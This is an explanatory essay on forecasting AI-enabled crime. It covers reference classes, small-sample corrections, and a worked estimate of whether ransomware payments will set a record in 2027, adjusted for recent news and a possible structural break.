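Failures are the hardest cases to list, because people remember the crimes that grew. A forecaster asking whether a new AI crime will become a lasting trade might think of ransomware, booters and online drug markets, which all did. With so few cases, a raw frequency of 100% is not believable. The correction that Freitas-Groff used for threatening inventions can be written for any number of successes:

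estimate = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1)

Three successes in three cases give 3.5 ÷ 4, or 88%. But Rowhammer never spread, the criminal chatbots of 2023 mostly disappointed their buyers, and no lone hacker launched a major worm with the leaked NSA tools. Adding those three as failures gives 3.5 ÷ 7, or 50%.

A dated list of predicted threats is a better source of past cases than memory. A forecaster could, for example, take every new threat that security companies predicted for 2015 and find out what became of each one. The companies' habit of exaggerating helps, because it means the list will include many threats that came to nothing. The list will still miss crimes that nobody predicted.

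### Scoring cases on their causes

Lists of AI risks usually group harms by technique, which is a poor basis for choosing past cases. The *International AI Safety Report*, as summarized by ASIS International, puts defamation, extortion and fraud together under deepfakes. Voice-cloning fraud and fake videos made to humiliate someone may use similar software, but different things would stop them from spreading.

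Four questions about causes separate the cases better. A past market gets two points on each question if it matches the AI harm, one if it partly matches and none if it doesn't.

- **Who bears the cost?** If it falls on customers' spending, as in piracy, the loss has a ceiling. Fraud can take a victim's savings.
- **What limits scale?** It may be skill, routine labour, the number of people who will pay or the capacity to launder money. AI matters most where it removes the limit that was actually holding the crime back.
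- **Does the demand have a legal outlet?** Cheap streaming drew people away from pirated music, but many harms have no lawful equivalent.
- **Who can cut off supply?** A few banks could stop sales of counterfeit software. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

For a forecast of AI-assisted bulk fraud, spam scores one point on cost, because most of the harm it did was lost time and filtering, with only a small part stolen money. It also scores one on limits and one on legal outlets, since some spam sold pills that people could buy elsewhere. It scores two on supply, because mail providers and banks obstruct both spam and AI-assisted fraud. That gives spam five points out of eight. Music piracy scores perhaps one in total, for the payment and hosting firms that can act against it, so spam should count for about five times as much.

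These scores are rough, so two people should assign them separately and then compare them. If their scores differ by three points or more, they probably have different ideas of how the crime works, which is worth checking before anyone calculates a probability.

### Four AI harms and the past cases that fit them

A single market rarely matches an AI harm on every cause, so it is often better to borrow one feature than a whole history.

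| AI harm | Most useful features of past markets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraud | Spam: the scarcity of people who will pay, the cost of handling replies and the reliance on a few banks | Messages were already cheap, so AI's effect depends on whether it also makes conversation and collection cheap |
| Sexual imagery | Piracy: quick adoption by ordinary users. Counterfeit software: persistent pressure on payment firms | Users need no criminal business, but many rely on apps, hosts and card payments. Piracy's later decline doesn't transfer, because the images have no legal substitute |
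| Intrusion | Ransomware: attacks rising while income falls. Worms: a few cases causing most of the damage | An attacker still has to turn access into money, while a destructive attack can cause huge losses and earn nothing |
| Trade in stolen model access | Fraud shops: websites that sell stolen card details and personal data | Stolen logins, like stolen cards, lose their value when the owner cancels them, and the sellers need a way to take payment |

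Fraud shops' income fell by half in 2024, to $220 million, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. In September of that year, American and Dutch authorities took down UAPS, a payment processor that hundreds of these shops used. Trade at those shops dropped quickly, but buyers moved to older, trusted shops such as Vclub and Bankomat, whose income rose. The takedown came too late in the year to explain the whole fall, and some shops had switched to Monero, a cryptocurrency the report doesn't count. A forecaster could reasonably expect similar action against sellers of stolen chatbot accounts to cause a sharp drop in trade, followed by a partial move to other sellers.

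The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA hacking tools is a closer precedent for the theft of a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, than stolen logins are. A company can cancel a stolen login, but it can't recall copied weights, just as the NSA couldn't recall its leaked tools. Participants in meetings described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) treated the theft of weights as a geopolitical risk because many kinds of people could adapt a stolen model or turn it into a weapon.

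### Combining several classes

A forecaster who uses several reference classes has to combine their base rates into one number. Freitas-Groff lists reasons for and against trusting each class, gives less weight to the ones he finds less credible, and then calculates both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The geometric mean gives small numbers much more influence. For the share of species that die out when a more intelligent one appears, his weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7%, about 13 times his weighted geometric mean of 0.5%.

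How to average the forecasts from different classes of past cases depends on why they disagree. If one class is probably the right model but the forecaster doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is correct because it averages over those possibilities. If each class gives a noisy measurement of the same thing, a geometric mean is more sensible. It is usually better to take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rather than of the probabilities, so that the forecasts of "yes" and "no" still add up to 100%.

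A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. Freitas-Groff replaced each 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value in the class. The small-sample correction also avoids the problem, because it never produces exactly 0% or 100%.

### How accurate expert forecasts have been

Asking experts may be easier than weighting past cases, but their record suggests that they forecast some questions better than others and that knowing the subject isn't enough to forecast well.

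In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions answered by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the abilities that worry people most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early-career and already inclined to expect fast progress. Their median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its ransomware model, was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from medium to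 high, and OpenAI did raise it. They were close on two other benchmarks and overestimated progress on a third.

The errors on biology were larger. For the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalists estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that ability after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had it in April 2025. On the experts' own figures, the forecast should therefore be 1.5%, five times their starting estimate, unless safeguards lower it. They thought safeguards could lower the risk substantially. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, they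 estimated that protections on the models and screening of DNA orders would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

These results mostly concern what AI models can do, and there is much less evidence on forecasts of what criminals do with them. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects poorly partly because they have so little good data to extrapolate from. The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about AI roughly threefold.

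Newer surveys can't be scored for years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If the risk were the same every year, 62% would mean about 4% a year. At that rate, there would be an 82% chance of five years without such an event, so a quiet five years would be weak evidence about whether the experts were right. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, has the same problem over a shorter period.

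Expert opinion is a reason to allow for rapid change in AI's abilities, but it can't yet replace the record of past crimes as a guide to how much harm to expect.

### Will ransomware payments set a record in 2027?

The question is whether Chainalysis's total for 2027 will exceed $1.25 billion, the highest figure it has published for 2023. Its early 2029 report will settle this, because Chainalysis will have had a year to trace payments it missed. Its first total, due in early 2028, will be a strong indication. Chainalysis has recently revised its first totals up by about 10%, so a first total of $1.15 billion would probably end up just above the 2023 record.

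The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives an expected final total of $900 million for 2025, the latest full year. Payments would have to rise by 39% in two years. The table shows how often they have done so. Its figures for 2019 to 2022 are from CPO Magazine.

| Period | Payments (millions) | Change | Rose at least 39%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | $220 to $983 | +347% | Yes |
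| 2020 to 2022 | $905 to $567 | −37% | No |
| 2021 to 2023 | $983 to $1,250 | +27% | No |
| 2022 to 2024 | $567 to $892 | +57% | Yes |
| 2023 to 2025 | $1,250 to about $900 | −28% | No |

Two periods out of five is 40%, and the small-sample correction changes this to 2.5 ÷ 6, or 42%. With only five cases, the same method gives a plausible range of 13% to 74% for the true rate. Even that range is too narrow, because the periods overlap, so a single unusual year affects two of them. Leaving out the first period, when ransomware was still a small business, lowers the corrected estimate to 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%.

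Another reference class is other cryptocurrency crime over the same period, 2023 to 2025. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that stolen funds rose from about $1.8 billion to more than $3.4 billion. That counts as a yes, although the total would hardly have changed without the $1.5 billion Bybit theft. Darknet markets grew by only about 13%, which counts as a no. Fraud shops also count as a no, because their income fell in 2024 and would have had to almost triple in 2025 to end 39% above its 2023 level. Burns Koven (2026) told another Senate committee that scams took a record $17 billion in 2025, but the rise is hard to measure because Chainalysis now adds suspected addresses to some of its totals. Counting scams as half a success gives 1.5 successes in four cases, and an estimate of (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5, or 40%.

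The broadest class is all online crime reported to the FBI. Reported losses grew by at least 60% in each of the four overlapping two-year periods from 2020 to 2025, which gives a base rate of 90% (4.5 ÷ 5).

| Class | Successes | Corrected estimate | Similarity of causes (out of 8) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware's own history | 2 of 5 | 42% | 6 | 60% |
| Other cryptocurrency crime | 1.5 of 4 | 40% | 3 | 30% |
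| All online crime reported to the FBI | 4 of 4 | 90% | 1 | 10% |

The scores and weights are illustrative. Ransomware's own past loses two points because its scale used to be limited by the number of networks gangs could enter and is now limited by the number of victims who will pay. The FBI's total gets one point because in both cases the people who lose money are victims. It doesn't score higher because much of that money goes to fake investments, which have legal alternatives, and often passes through banks.

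With these weights, the arithmetic mean is 46% and the geometric mean of the odds is 47%. Weighting all three classes equally would give 57%. The choice of class matters far more than the choice of average, since the estimates from the separate classes run from 40% to 90%.

### Adjusting for recent news

News about ransomware in 2026 was mixed. Coker (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, the most ever. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the security company Check Point also found record numbers of victims, but that several large organisations had refused big ransom demands.

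Nearly 80% of the incidents Coveware handled that quarter ended without a payment. The average payment fell 45% to about $1 million, while the median rose 167% to $400,000. The average matters more for this forecast because a few very large ransoms make up much of the total. If the share of victims who pay stayed the same, gangs would need 82% more victims to make up for that fall in the average. However, Coveware's clients aren't typical, and a handful of cases can change one quarter's average a lot.

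This news seems somewhat more likely in a world where 2027 falls short of the record than in one where it beats it. A forecaster who judges it 1.5 times as likely divides the odds by 1.5:

(0.46 ÷ 0.54) ÷ 1.5 = 0.57, which is a probability of 36%

A larger adjustment would be hard to defend because recent news has been a poor guide to this market. Chainalysis, the firm with the best data, was wrong in both directions within two years. In early 2023 it called the downward trend in payments clear, but payments then set a record. It later described 2022 as an anomaly, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Surpassed $1 Billion in 2023*. In mid-2024 payments were running 2% ahead of the previous year, and the company expected another record. Payments then slowed by about 35% in the second half, and the year ended 35% below 2023.

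### Allowing for a structural break

The 36% assumes that ransomware will go on behaving roughly as it has. The forecaster can allow for the chance that it won't with a mixture:

P = (1 − *r*) × P(class) + *r* × P(break)

Here *r* is the chance that a structural break has made the old frequencies a poor guide, P(class) is the forecast if there has been no break, and P(break) is the forecast if there has. P(break) needn't be high. AI agents might let small teams break into hundreds of companies and negotiate with all of them, which would make a record more likely, but they might also help companies fix flaws and restore their systems so quickly that hardly anyone pays.

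The table uses illustrative values of 70% for a break that favours attackers and 20% for one that favours defenders.

| Chance of a break (*r*) | Forecast if a break favours attackers | Forecast if a break favours defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 36% |
| 5% | 38% | 35% |
| 20% | 43% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 56% | 26% |

If the two kinds of break are equally likely, P(break) is 45%. With *r* at 20%, the forecast is then 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 45%, or 38%. Raising *r* to 40% raises the forecast only to 40%, so in this case people can disagree a great deal about whether AI has broken the pattern and still make almost the same forecast. Their forecasts would differ much more if they also disagreed about who benefits.

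The 20% value for *r* is a judgement. Two reasons not to set it near zero are that agents handled the negotiation in the JadePuffer case and that the experts tend to underestimate what AI can do. A reason not to set it as high as 60% is that ransom income fell by 28% between 2023 and 2025 but stayed within the range of the previous few years, even as models improved.

### Updating the chance of a break

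To change *r* consistently, the forecaster chooses in advance what would count as evidence and how likely it would be with and without a break. Bayes' rule then gives the new value:

new *r* = (*r* × chance of the evidence if there is a break) ÷ (overall chance of the evidence)

Suppose the evidence is that, by the middle of 2027, police or researchers document three unrelated gangs whose AI agents negotiate most of their ransoms. The forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance if there has been a break and a 10% chance if there hasn't. If it happens, *r* rises from 20% to

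(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

It would also suggest that the break favours attackers, so the forecast would rise to 56%. If the deadline passes without such evidence, *r* falls only to 10% and the forecast to 37%. A lack of evidence counts for less because gangs that had automated their negotiations might well go unnoticed for a few months.

Some news should change P(class) but not *r*. Chainalysis found that payments to initial access brokers tend to rise along with ransom payments, so a sharp rise in broker payments would be an early sign of an ordinary good year for gangs. Broker payments in 2025 were about the same as in previous years. A record number of claimed attacks is weak evidence of a break, since claims have risen while gangs' income has fallen.

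*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research finding that expert forecasters update more often than other people, and in smaller steps. Coveware's quarterly reports would be a good time to review this forecast.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lower score is better. A forecast of 38% would score 0.38², or 0.14, if 2027 falls short of the record, and 0.62², or 0.38, if it sets a new one. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

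A single score is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an event's true chance is 38%, and one forecaster says 38% while a rival says 60%. The rival would get the better score 38% of the time, and it would take about 80 such questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

Collecting 80 annual ransomware totals would take too long, so a forecaster should add questions to the forecast that settle sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on developments 6 to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. Suitable questions would include whether Chainalysis's first ransomware total for 2026 exceeds the $820 million it first reported for 2025, and whether more than a quarter of Coveware's cases end in payment in any quarter of 2027.

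Recording the forecast at every stage also helps, because scoring each stage over many questions shows which steps improve accuracy. In this example, the forecast was 42% from ransomware's own history, 46% after adding the other classes, 36% after the news and 38% after allowing for a break. If adjusting for news usually makes the score worse, the forecaster should stop doing it.

### Two common errors

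The easiest error is to choose the reference class that gives the answer you want. An advocate for tougher AI laws could say that online crime losses have grown fast enough every time, and quote 90%. A company defending its models could start the ransomware series in 2020 and quote 30%, and both calculations would be correct. Forecasters can make it harder to bias the choice by writing down the classes and their scores before calculating anything, and by publishing the estimates from classes they gave little weight. A colleague who doesn't know which answer the forecaster hopes for can also repeat the scoring.

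The opposite error is to start from a sound base rate and adjust until it no longer matters. Suppose a forecaster at 36% reads five alarming reports and judges each one 1.5 times as likely to appear if a record is coming as if one is not. The odds rise by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 times, and the forecast reaches 81%. But the reports may all describe the same few attacks, in which case the forecaster should adjust only once for all five. Raising *r* a little after every new model release has the same effect, since the old frequencies no longer affect the forecast once *r* reaches 100%. A forecaster can avoid this by deciding beforehand what evidence would change *r* and leaving it unchanged when a release provides none.
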